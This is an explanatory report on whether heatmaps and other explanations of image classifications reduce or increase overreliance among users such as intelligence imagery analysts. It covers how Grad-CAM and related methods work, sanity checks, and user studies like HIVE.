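# Heatmaps and other explanations of image classifications: their effect on overreliance and their fitness for intelligence imagery tools

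## Image classifiers, explanations and overreliance

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "tank" or "lorikeet", to an image. Its developers collect many images that people have already labelled, instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. Given a new image, the trained classifier calculates a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score, usually along with the score. A typical output is "This is a cat (p = 0.93)", an example from *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), which describes work funded by the US military's research agency.

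The 0.93 is the confidence score. People usually read it as the probability that the label is right. That reading is safe only if someone has checked the scores against known answers and found that labels scored 0.93 are right about 93% of the time. Training alone does not ensure this match. A classifier can give a wrong label a high score, and an ordinary classifier has to pick from the labels it knows even when the picture shows something else.

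Imagery analysts, who work out what satellite and aerial pictures show and what it means, now receive output of this kind. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs Maven, a system that finds and labels objects in imagery and video. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, explained in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that people label data, the labelled data are used to build a model, and running new imagery through the model yields detections "that we, as humans, can use". According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (GEOINT means geospatial intelligence), one use of such detections is to direct analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. The analyst then has to decide whether the label is correct and whether the object deserves a report or a closer look.

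How much weight the label gets at that point is largely up to the analyst. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, draws on the experience of a former NGA director for analysis to describe the practice as of January 2026. Analysts still do much of the scanning by hand. They treat the machine's output as advice and validate it themselves, in part because they are personally accountable for judgments that may influence military action. Pierson thinks this caution takes too much time and wants machines to make the first pass, but also reports that there is "limited doctrine for handling confidence scores". Meanwhile, in a request to industry covered in Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI*, NGA requires new tools to provide confidence metrics to guide analysts. An analyst may therefore see a score of 0.93 beside a label and have no settled rule for using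 it.

### Three kinds of explanation

An explanation is anything a tool shows beside a label to indicate why the classifier gave that label. The most common kind for images is the heatmap, an overlay marking the regions that most influenced the label. Researchers also call it a saliency map or attribution map.

A heatmap shows which pixels of an image influenced a classifier's label. In one version, a transparent overlay colours the most influential pixels red, the areas around them yellow, and the pixels that hardly mattered blue. If a photograph of a lighthouse on a headland is labelled "lighthouse" and the red covers the lantern and upper part of the tower, the label seems to rest on sensible grounds. If the red covers the waves, a viewer may suspect that the classifier has merely learned to associate lighthouses with coastline and would give the same label to a beach hut. Other versions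 don't use colours. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, illustrates them with a photograph of a lighthouse, from which three methods each select the 5% of the image that they rate most relevant. Every version shows where the influential pixels are, but the viewer has to guess how the classifier used them.

A second kind of explanation shows the user other images. Nearest-neighbour examples are the training images in the predicted class that are most similar to the input, so an analyst who gets the label "tank" would see the new image next to the most similar tanks from the training set. Designers can also choose examples by other criteria. Turek's 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describes a medical tool that explains a classifier's decision about pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with images that show the condition and images that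 do not. An algorithm selects the examples that should best teach the user why the classifier made that decision.

Explanations can also take the form of text. In Gunning and Aha's cat example, the explanation reads "It has fur, whiskers, claws", beside a picture of one such feature. Text can name the feature, which a heatmap cannot, but it may describe the image accurately without describing what the classifier relied on. In 2016 DARPA considered training a second network, similar to those that write image captions, to produce the explanations without explicitly identifying the features inside the first. Such a network could correctly write that the animal has whiskers when the classifier had relied on a sofa in the picture.

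### The hope behind explanations

An analyst cannot tell from a label alone whether it is correct, and the confidence score is only a rough guide. An explanation is supposed to show the evidence behind the label so that the analyst, who knows about vehicles and terrain, can judge whether that evidence is good. For example, the analyst would accept the label "tank" if the classifier based it on the vehicle's turret, but reject it if the classifier based it on the mud around the vehicle.

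The largest public trial of this idea was the explainable-AI programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military research agency. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the programme was formulated in 2015 and the research ran for four years from 2017. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA asked for techniques that let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The call's first example of an end user is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm and needs to know why it picked out certain activity for further investigation.

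According to the call, analysts must prune the algorithms' false alarms, notice when performance drifts as conditions change, and spend time working out whether each recommended item supports or contradicts the hypothesis under study. The call states that effective explanations "would greatly help with all of these tasks." Gunning's (2016) slides for prospective applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, express the same hope. In them, a user of the AI of the day asks "When can I trust you?", and a user of the explainable system says "I know when to trust you".

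In its call, DARPA allowed that explanations might contribute "positively or negatively" to a user's performance. The test plan that Gunning and Aha describe had users do the same task with explanations, with partial explanations, with no explanations, and with a conventional system. By 2021 the programme's user studies had involved 12,700 participants, across many kinds of system and explanation, and Turek reports mixed results. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Their performance improved only where the task was difficult enough for an explanation to help, and the mental effort of interpreting the explanation could hinder them. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is what the original hope requires. Heatmaps in particular have a worse record. Müller cites studies in which they led people to agree uncritically with wrong labels.

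Tests on people remained rare outside the programme. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found only 126, or 0.7%, that validated their methods with human participants.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting a machine output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers that measured such behaviour, uses the terms this way. It applies "appropriate reliance" only to people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An analyst who checks every detection by hand but rejects many correct ones does not meet that standard, and neither does an analyst who accepts every detection.

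Automation bias is the general tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. Raees and Papangelis list it among the causes of overreliance, along with complacency and the belief that the system is better at the job. Researchers can count overreliance in experiments because it is a behaviour, but automation bias is only one possible reason for it. For example, someone who studies a blurred image carefully, finds the wrong label plausible and accepts it has over-relied by the definition above, even though they checked the image.

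A stricter definition of overreliance tries to exclude people who would have made the mistake anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) takes it from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Participants give their own answer, see the machine's, then answer again. Overreliance occurs only when the first answer was right, the machine's was wrong, and the participant switched. Researchers can calculate how often participants kept their answer when they were right and the machine was wrong, as a share of all such cases; a perfect score is 1. The calculation excludes cases where the participant and the machine agreed from the start, because it is impossible to tell whether the participant relied on the machine.

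### Measuring the effect of an explanation

The two-step procedure needs an answer given before the machine's. Many tools show the label at once, and a simpler method suits them. Researchers divide the machine's outputs into right and wrong ones and calculate two rates:

- the share of right labels that people accept;
- the share of wrong labels that people accept, or wrong-acceptance rate.

Neither rate is much use for judging an explanation without a no-explanation baseline, because people accept some wrong labels whether or not a heatmap comes with them. The baseline group sees the same kind of images with the label, and perhaps the confidence score, but no explanation. The difference between the groups is the effect of the explanation. Comparing people who have an explained classifier with people who have no machine help is a different and much easier test to pass, because the label alone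 may account for any improvement. Müller mentions an earlier review, covering many sorts of data, in which explained AI improved on unaided human performance but not on AI without explanations.

A study needs to report both how often people accept right labels and how often they accept wrong ones. If a heatmap makes people more likely to accept any label, both rates will rise, and reporting only the first would make the heatmap look like a success. Overall accuracy can also hide the problem, as an invented example shows. A classifier labels 100 images, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. One group of analysts sees the labels and scores, and a comparable group also sees heatmaps. An analyst decides correctly by accepting a right label or rejecting a wrong one.

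| | Label and score | Label, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, of 80 | 64 (80%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong labels accepted, of 20 | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) |
| Wrong labels rejected, of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 76 | 76 |

Accuracy is 76% in both groups, but analysts with the heatmap accept four more correct labels and four more incorrect ones. They accept 60% of incorrect labels, compared with 40% for analysts without it. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect labels, a simple measure of how well analysts tell them apart, shrinks from 40 percentage points to 25. Anyone who receives the accepted labels therefore gets 12 errors in 80 with the heatmap, compared with 8 in 72 without it.

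The arithmetic behind this is general. Write *p* for the share of labels that are right, *a* for the acceptance rate on right labels and *w* for the wrong-acceptance rate. Then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*).

Accuracy stays the same whenever the rise in *w* is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the rise in *a*. With 80 labels in 100 right, that ratio is 4, so a five-point gain on right labels offsets a twenty-point loss on wrong ones. With 95 in 100 right, the ratio is 19, and a one-point gain can offset a nineteen-point loss. Overall accuracy thus becomes a worse guide to overreliance as classifiers improve. An analyst who blindly accepted all 100 labels in the example would score 80%, better than either group, while catching no errors. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to judging reliance by performance alone, since people who go along with an accurate system do well without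 judging anything.

The heatmap in the example may still be a useful tool, because it also cut the number of correct labels that analysts rejected, from 16 to 12. An agency might accept that trade-off if missing a real tank is much worse than reporting one that isn't there, but it needs to know both rates to decide.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system, which is easier than measuring how much they rely on it. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used subjective measures alongside behavioural ones. But trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour, and it can differ from reliance. A person may distrust a system but still depend on it because they lack time or an alternative. Another may trust it highly because it tends to agree with them.

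Another problem is that a trust rating usually concerns the system as a whole, whereas overreliance depends on what a person does with particular labels. Two analysts could both rate their trust at six out of seven even if one accepted 8 of the 20 wrong labels above and the other accepted 12. If a heatmap raised the average rating from five to six, people's decisions could have improved, worsened or stayed the same. DARPA's evaluation scheme accordingly listed user satisfaction, task performance and trust as separate measures. Studies in Müller's review often found that heatmaps raised people's reported trust in the AI without improving the joint performance of people and AI.

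## How a heatmap is computed and what it leaves out

The many methods of computing a heatmap can give different results for the same image and label. One of the most widely used is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, the type of image classifier used in most heatmap research.

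### Grad-CAM step by step

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer before it and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects. A channel is the grid of responses from one filter. In VGG-16, a network from 2014 that many of these studies use, each channel of the last convolutional layer is a grid of 14 × 14 numbers. The top left of that grid still corresponds to the top left of the picture. Later layers lose this correspondence because they combine all the positions into a single score for each label. Grad-CAM therefore takes its map from the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex but still have a location.

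To make a heatmap for the label "tank", the software runs the image through the network and takes the tank score, *y*, before the network converts its scores into percentages. It then calculates a gradient for every number in every channel: the rate at which the tank score would change if that number rose slightly. Averaging the gradients within a channel gives the channel a single weight:

α*ₖ* = (1/*Z*) × Σ*ᵢⱼ* ∂*y*/∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*)

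Here *Aₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the response of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*, and *Z* is the number of squares in the grid. A positive weight means that, on average, the channel's pattern raises the tank score. The software multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together square by square, and replaces negative totals with zero:

map(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ*ₖ* α*ₖ* × *Aₖ*(*i*, *j*))

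Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values in the map to zero because they wanted only the regions that raise the score. Negative squares are likely to belong to other objects, and without this step the maps sometimes covered more than the labelled object. The software then stretches the small grid to the size of the image, blending neighbouring values, and colours it. The whole process is quick because it takes only one run forwards through the network and part of a run backwards.

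To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose there are two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, with channel 1 responding to turret-like shapes and channel 2 to foliage.

| Square | Response, channel 1 | Response, channel 2 | Gradient, channel 1 | Gradient, channel 2 | Weighted sum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
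| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The gradients average 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.25 for channel 2. The top left square therefore gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2.0 and becomes the reddest part of the heatmap. The bottom left square, which is all foliage, gets −1.0, which is set to zero.

The bottom right square gets 1.0, twice as much as the top right, although both of its gradients are zero, which means a small change there would not alter the tank score. The square is highlighted only because channel 1 responds there and Grad-CAM applies the channel's average weight to every square. *There and Back Again* (2020) also points out this feature of the method.

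The same thing happens in realistic networks. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau altered a VGG-16 network so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the label. The network still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of test images. When they gave it pictures with one object in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable part, Grad-CAM highlighted both. Their measure compares the size of the map's values in the unusable strip with their size over the whole map. The strip scored about 22%, when the correct figure was zero. A uniform map would have scored 49%, so Grad-CAM did partly reflect the restriction. Of the eight methods they tested, only HiResCAM scored zero. It multiplies each response by the gradient at its own square instead of the channel's average gradient. Doing this would also blank out the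 bottom right square in the table.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. When a 14 × 14 map is laid over an image 224 pixels wide, each square covers 16 pixels a side, though the smooth colouring hides this. The technology news site The Decoder reported on a chest X-ray study in which researchers suspected that enlarging the maps from 14 × 14 to around 2,000 × 2,000 pixels had contributed to poor results. At that size, each square covers about 143 pixels a side. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, that would be about 43 metres, several times the length of a tank.

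### Integrated gradients and perturbation methods

Integrated gradients assigns a value to every pixel, so it avoids the coarse grid. Its designers wanted to solve a problem with simple pixel gradients. If half a tank is enough to bring the tank score close to its maximum, small changes to the complete image barely move the score, and the gradients on the tank are close to zero. The method therefore starts from a baseline image, usually all black, brightens it gradually into the real image, and adds up each pixel's gradients along the way:

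contribution of pixel *i* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*))/∂*xᵢ* d*t*

In this formula, *x* is the real image, *b* the baseline, *F* the output for the chosen label, and *t* runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (real image). The pixels' contributions add up to the difference between the output for the real image and the output for the baseline. The software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, each requiring a separate gradient calculation.

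The method treats black as "no evidence". The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from a black baseline, so a pixel that is black in the real image always gets a score of zero. That could mislead an analyst if the classifier recognised a vehicle by its shadow.

Perturbation methods change the image and measure how the classifier's confidence score changes. The simplest, occlusion, covers a small region with a black patch, runs the classifier again and subtracts the new score from the old one. A large drop marks the region as important. Moving the patch one pixel at a time across a 224 × 224 image takes about 50,000 runs. Larger steps need fewer runs but give a coarser map. LIME, a related method, divides the image into irregular regions of similar pixels and perturbs those instead.

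Occlusion is easy to interpret because it measures how the classifier's score changes when a region is covered. But a black square may resemble something the classifier has learned, so the patch can add information as well as remove it. Occlusion also tests one region at a time. If a picture contains two tanks and either is enough for the label, hiding one leaves the score unchanged, and the map may mark neither as important.

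These methods do not agree closely. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 images and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 means identical rankings of the image regions. They presented this as a success because the older methods they tested did worse. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) found that methods often disagree on the same image, with some marking only a small part of the object or even the background.

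### A comparison on natural features

In *Explainable GeoAI*, Hsu and Li (2023) compared Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion on 826 images of natural features, including craters, rivers, volcanoes and sand dunes. Their VGG-16 classifier labelled 88% of its test images correctly. For each method, they counted how many maps met each of six goals. Some goals applied only to certain images, such as those with several objects of the same type.

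| Goal | Images | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark several objects of the same type | 73 | 30% | 71% | 79% |
| Mark several features of one object | 214 | 31% | 81% | 89% |
| Follow the object's shape | 826 | 76% | 44% | 79% |
| Mark the important regions | 826 | 81% | 58% | 87% |
| Stay clear when the image has several high-contrast areas | 207 | 86% | 87% | 53% |
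| Stay clear when the object blends into its background | 152 | 82% | 78% | 50% |

No method did well on everything. Grad-CAM marked an oval crater as a circle, and in one image it highlighted the ground around sand dunes instead of the dunes. Integrated gradients followed shapes well, but in a picture of an erupting volcano it also highlighted the gas plume and the coastline. Occlusion tended to mark one volcano of several, for the reason given above. Hsu and Li found much the same on a second set of 540 images.

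The percentages measure how well a map matches a person's idea of the object, not how well it reflects the classifier. If the classifier identified dunes by the ground around them, a map of that ground would be correct but would count as a failure here. Hsu and Li think the dune map was an artefact, partly because the other two methods highlighted the dunes, so they recommend using several methods together. That may suit a developer with time to investigate, but an analyst with three conflicting maps has no obvious way to choose between them. Analysts most need help with the classifier's mistakes, which Hsu and Li left for later study.

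### Where, but not what

Even an accurate heatmap marks only location. If the area over a vehicle labelled "tank" is red, the classifier may have recognised the turret, responded to the camouflage pattern, or given the label it gives to any large vehicle on tracks. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this limit with a photograph labelled "tiger cat". Grad-CAM marked the cat, but it was unclear from the map why the network had predicted that particular kind of cat.

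To fix this, they combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards negative ones along the way. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, showed the cat's stripes and pointed ears in sharp detail. The viewer still has to infer that the stripe pattern itself mattered, and the sharp detail turned out to be less trustworthy than it looked.

The location shown by a heatmap can be enough to reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong part of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Heatmaps showed that the network was using faces and hairstyles. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. The people reading these heatmaps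 were developers looking for a general flaw, and they could test their suspicion by retraining the network.

In a well-known set of training photographs, about 20% of the horse pictures had watermarks, and a classifier can learn to use such a mark as a shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) warns that the explanation for a particular image may not reveal a shortcut, even when the classifier uses it consistently. For an analyst with one image, a sensible-looking map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works sensibly in general. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, concluded more broadly from experiments across several methods that heatmaps do not provide enough information to explain a network's accuracy, how its classes relate to each other,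 or the effect of modifying an image.

### Wrong labels get maps too

The software can compute a heatmap for any label, but it normally uses the classifier's top choice, whether or not that choice is correct. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example is a tank and the classifier calls it a truck. If the channel weights for "truck" are 0.4 and −0.1, the four squares get 1.6, 0.6, 0 and 0.8, compared with 2.0, 0.5, 0 and 1.0 for "tank". Software usually rescales each map so that its highest value is the deepest red, which would make the two overlays look almost the same. The rescaling also removes any sign that one label had a lower score than the other.

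*Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021) examined Grad-CAM maps of misclassified images. When the image contained another object that matched the wrong label, the map highlighted that object, and an analyst could spot the mistake. When the only object was the one the classifier had mislabelled, the map covered all of it. Selvaraju and colleagues had noticed something similar in VGG-16's errors, writing that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". They considered this a strength because it helped researchers understand the errors. But a reasonable explanation of a wrong label may mislead someone deciding whether to accept the label, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

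Some pairs of labels produce more distinct maps than others. In a picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's map for "cat" covers the cat and its map for "dog" covers the dog. *There and Back Again* found that the maps for a network's most and least likely labels tended to highlight opposite areas. The contrast is weaker between a network's top two labels. Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025), in *CASE*, computed maps for these two labels on images that four networks had labelled correctly, and tested whether the most highlighted 5% of pixels typically overlapped by less than half. Grad-CAM failed this test on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. It passed on DenseNet-201, but failed there too when they took the map from a different layer.

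Williamson and colleagues were presenting a competing method, also called CASE, which subtracts the evidence that a label shares with the labels the network most often confuses with it. It passed on all four networks. But a large overlap isn't always a defect. If the top two labels are both species of bird and the picture contains one bird, the evidence for both is on the bird, so a correct map of either should cover it. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) found a clearer failure in images with only one relevant feature, where several methods highlighted that feature even for a label to which it contributed nothing.

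### Sanity checks

A heatmap can look convincing while having little to do with the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise everyday objects and animals, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back block by block. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but could only guess on new ones, so their maps should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

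Grad-CAM and simple pixel gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed practically unchanged however much of the network was randomized. Integrated gradients fell in between. After the weights in several blocks were randomized, a bird in the picture was still visible in the map, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the label had disappeared. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the picture's pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. The researchers concluded that people cannot judge by eye whether a map depends on the classifier.

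Later work supports that conclusion but casts doubt on using the tests to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found two further problems. The usual way of comparing maps before and after randomisation favours noise, so a map of random speckles gets an excellent score. Also, randomising only the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the later layers cannot respond to it either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

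Binder and colleagues still accept that a good map should depend on what the network has learned, but they object to choosing or rejecting a method on this test alone. Passing does not guarantee an accurate map. Grad-CAM passed in 2018 but highlights areas that a network cannot use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests from classifiers that label a whole image to detectors, which also locate each object, and reported that explanations for one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

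### Quality scores and users' results

Developers often rate heatmaps with mathematical scores, which are cheaper than experiments on people. For one common score, deletion, they black out the most highlighted pixels first and measure how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. Another measures how much of the highlighting lies within a hand-drawn box around the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found that researchers calculated such scores inconsistently, that the differences affected the results, and that rankings of heatmap methods based on these scores could be untrustworthy.

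Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested whether the scores predict how useful the maps are to people. They assigned 166 graduates in information or communication technology to one of three methods: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images from one class with their heatmaps. They estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, then predicted which of six other images it would label correctly. In an AI-focused task like this one, people judge the classifier's behaviour rather than use its help to decide what an image shows.

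Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical scores and Grad-CAM on two, but people did best with Grad-CAM. Their estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. The Grad-CAM group also made fewer wrong predictions about individual images than the LIME group, though not significantly fewer than the Guided Backpropagation group. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, so those ratings would not have identified the best method either.

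Some of the scores were better for classes where people's estimates were worse. One score penalises maps that change when the image changes slightly, yet with Grad-CAM and LIME, people's estimates were better for classes whose maps changed more. Only deletion and the box score showed no significant relationship in the wrong direction. These results come from 12 classes and one classifier, ResNet-50, a design from 2015, so they may not hold elsewhere. Grad-CAM's advantage was only two or three percentage points, and because every participant saw heatmaps, the experiment cannot show whether Grad-CAM was better than no heatmap.

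## Experiments in which people accepted wrong labels that came with explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) measured how often people accept right and wrong labels that come with an explanation. HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) is a set of tasks for testing different kinds of explanations on people. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

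The studies covered Grad-CAM and three classifiers that produce their own explanations. BagNet scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the scores that produced the label. ProtoPNet represents each class by a set of prototypes, which are small patches of training images. It finds the region of the new image most similar to each prototype, and its explanation shows the prototypes of the predicted class beside their matching regions. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and, at each step, chooses a branch by whether the prototype is present in the image. Kim and colleagues tested all four methods on photographs of 200 bird species, which non-experts struggle to tell apart. They also tested Grad-CAM and BagNet on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of everyday objects and animals.

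### Accepting labels one at a time

In the agreement task, participants saw ten images one at a time, five that the classifier had labeled correctly and five incorrectly, each with an explanation for the classifier's label. They answered on a four-point scale from "confident" that the label was incorrect to "confident" that it was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the labels because anyone who read "canoe" beside a picture could check the label without looking at the explanation.

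| Explanation and images | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong labels in all six studies, and about 60% on average. The 50 participants who saw Grad-CAM explanations of bird classifications accepted 181 of 250 right labels and 168 of 250 wrong ones.

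People may have a high wrong-acceptance rate because they can't tell wrong labels from right ones, or because they tend to say yes when in doubt. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two causes. It assumes that each label seems more or less plausible to a person, who accepts every label above some threshold of plausibility. Right labels seem more plausible on average, but plausibility varies from image to image, so the plausibility values for right and wrong labels form overlapping bell curves.

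As before, let *a* be the acceptance rate on right labels and *w* the wrong-acceptance rate. Then

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*w*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*a*) + *z*(*w*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a sensitivity of 0, a person cannot tell right labels from wrong ones. If half the labels were right, a person who leans neither way would judge 69% of them all correctly at a sensitivity of 1, and 84% at 2. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves, and it is negative for someone who leans towards yes.

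For Grad-CAM on birds, *z*(0.724) is 0.595 and *z*(0.672) is 0.445, so sensitivity is about 0.15 and the criterion about −0.52. Participants leaned strongly towards answering yes and could barely tell correct labels from wrong ones. In the other five studies, sensitivity ranges from 0.04 to 0.53 and the criterion from −0.34 to −0.44.

Participants' low sensitivity reduced their accuracy more than their lean toward accepting labels did. They judged 52.6% of the labels correctly. With the same sensitivity and no lean, they would have judged 53% correctly, because they would have accepted fewer wrong labels (47%) but also fewer right ones (53%). Urging such people to be more sceptical would therefore change which mistakes they make without reducing the number much.

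The tendency to accept labels was not necessarily unreasonable. Half of the labels in the agreement task were wrong, but the bird classifier was right on 81.0% of its test images. Accepting every label would have been the best strategy for someone who expected that accuracy and could barely tell correct labels from wrong ones.

These figures are calculated from group averages, which can understate sensitivity when some people accept labels more readily than others. For example, if one person accepts 98% of right labels and 84% of wrong ones, and another accepts 16% and 2%, each has a sensitivity of 1. But their average rates are 57% and 43%, which give a sensitivity of only 0.34. Averaging could have lowered the figure for the bird study too, where participants' scores had standard deviations of 21.5 points on right labels and 24.3 on wrong ones. But each person saw only five images of each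 kind, so luck alone would produce standard deviations of 20 or 21 points, and the participants probably differed less than the two people in the example. Five images are also too few to calculate a useful sensitivity for any one person.

### The effect of hiding the label's name

The low sensitivity is partly a result of the design. Participants saw a bird and a heatmap but no species name, so unlike an analyst who reads the label "tank", they did not know what the object in the image was supposed to be.

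Kim and colleagues partly filled this gap with another version of the task, described in the supplementary material for *HIVE*. Participants also saw three example images from the class the classifier had chosen. With Grad-CAM on birds, acceptance of right labels rose from 72.4% to 83.2%, while acceptance of wrong labels fell only from 67.2% to 63.2%. Sensitivity rose from 0.15 to 0.62, a large improvement, but most of it came from accepting more right labels. Participants' lean towards yes also grew, from −0.52 to −0.65. On ImageNet, the examples slightly raised acceptance of wrong labels with Grad-CAM, from 55.2% to 56.4%, and lowered it with BagNet, from 64.4% to 57.2%.

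### Choosing between four explanations

Kim and colleagues treated a second exercise, the distinction task, as their main test. Participants saw an image with four explanations, each for a different label, and picked the one they believed belonged to the right label. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The explanations were for the classifier's four highest-scoring labels if it had labelled the image correctly, and for its top three labels and the right one if it had not.

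People shown Grad-CAM explanations for bird images picked the right label for 71.2% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly, but only 26.4% of those it had mislabelled. With BagNet, the figures were 45.6% and 32.0%. On ImageNet, they fell from 51.2% to 30.0% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 26.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues tested the other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, only on correctly labelled images because the explanations were so complex. People picked the right label for 54.5% of the images with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

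The drop with Grad-CAM probably occurred because Kim and colleagues scaled the four heatmaps together, so that a label with stronger evidence had a redder map. Participants who went for the most convincing map would tend to pick the classifier's first choice, even when it was wrong. Another result supports this explanation. Participants also had to guess which of the four labels the classifier had chosen, and they could often tell this from the maps, but not whether the label was correct. On mislabelled birds, they identified the classifier's choice 53.6% of the time and the right label 26.4% of the time.

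In a further version with ImageNet pictures, Kim and colleagues told participants the name of the right class, but this did not help. Scores with Grad-CAM on mislabelled images went from 30.0% to 27.2%. The researchers suggest that the name may have drawn people towards maps that fitted the object closely, and a map for a wrong label can fit the object just as well.

Participants valued the explanations even though these had hardly helped them to spot errors. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. On average, they wanted 6.2% more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more for a high-risk use such as autonomous driving. Some were surprised by their results, and one wrote that they had expected to do "a bit better".

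### Whether explanations increased acceptance

None of these results shows that explanations made people accept more wrong labels. Kim and colleagues compared their participants with chance rather than with a group that saw no explanations. They reasoned that, with the label names hidden, such a group would have had no relevant information. That is a fair reason if the aim is to measure how much people can learn from an explanation, but it leaves open how often the same people would have accepted the same labels without one. Müller cites HIVE, along with work such as that of Nguyen and colleagues (2021), for the finding that heatmaps can increase agreement without improving accuracy, but HIVE can show only that acceptance was high, not that explanations increased it.

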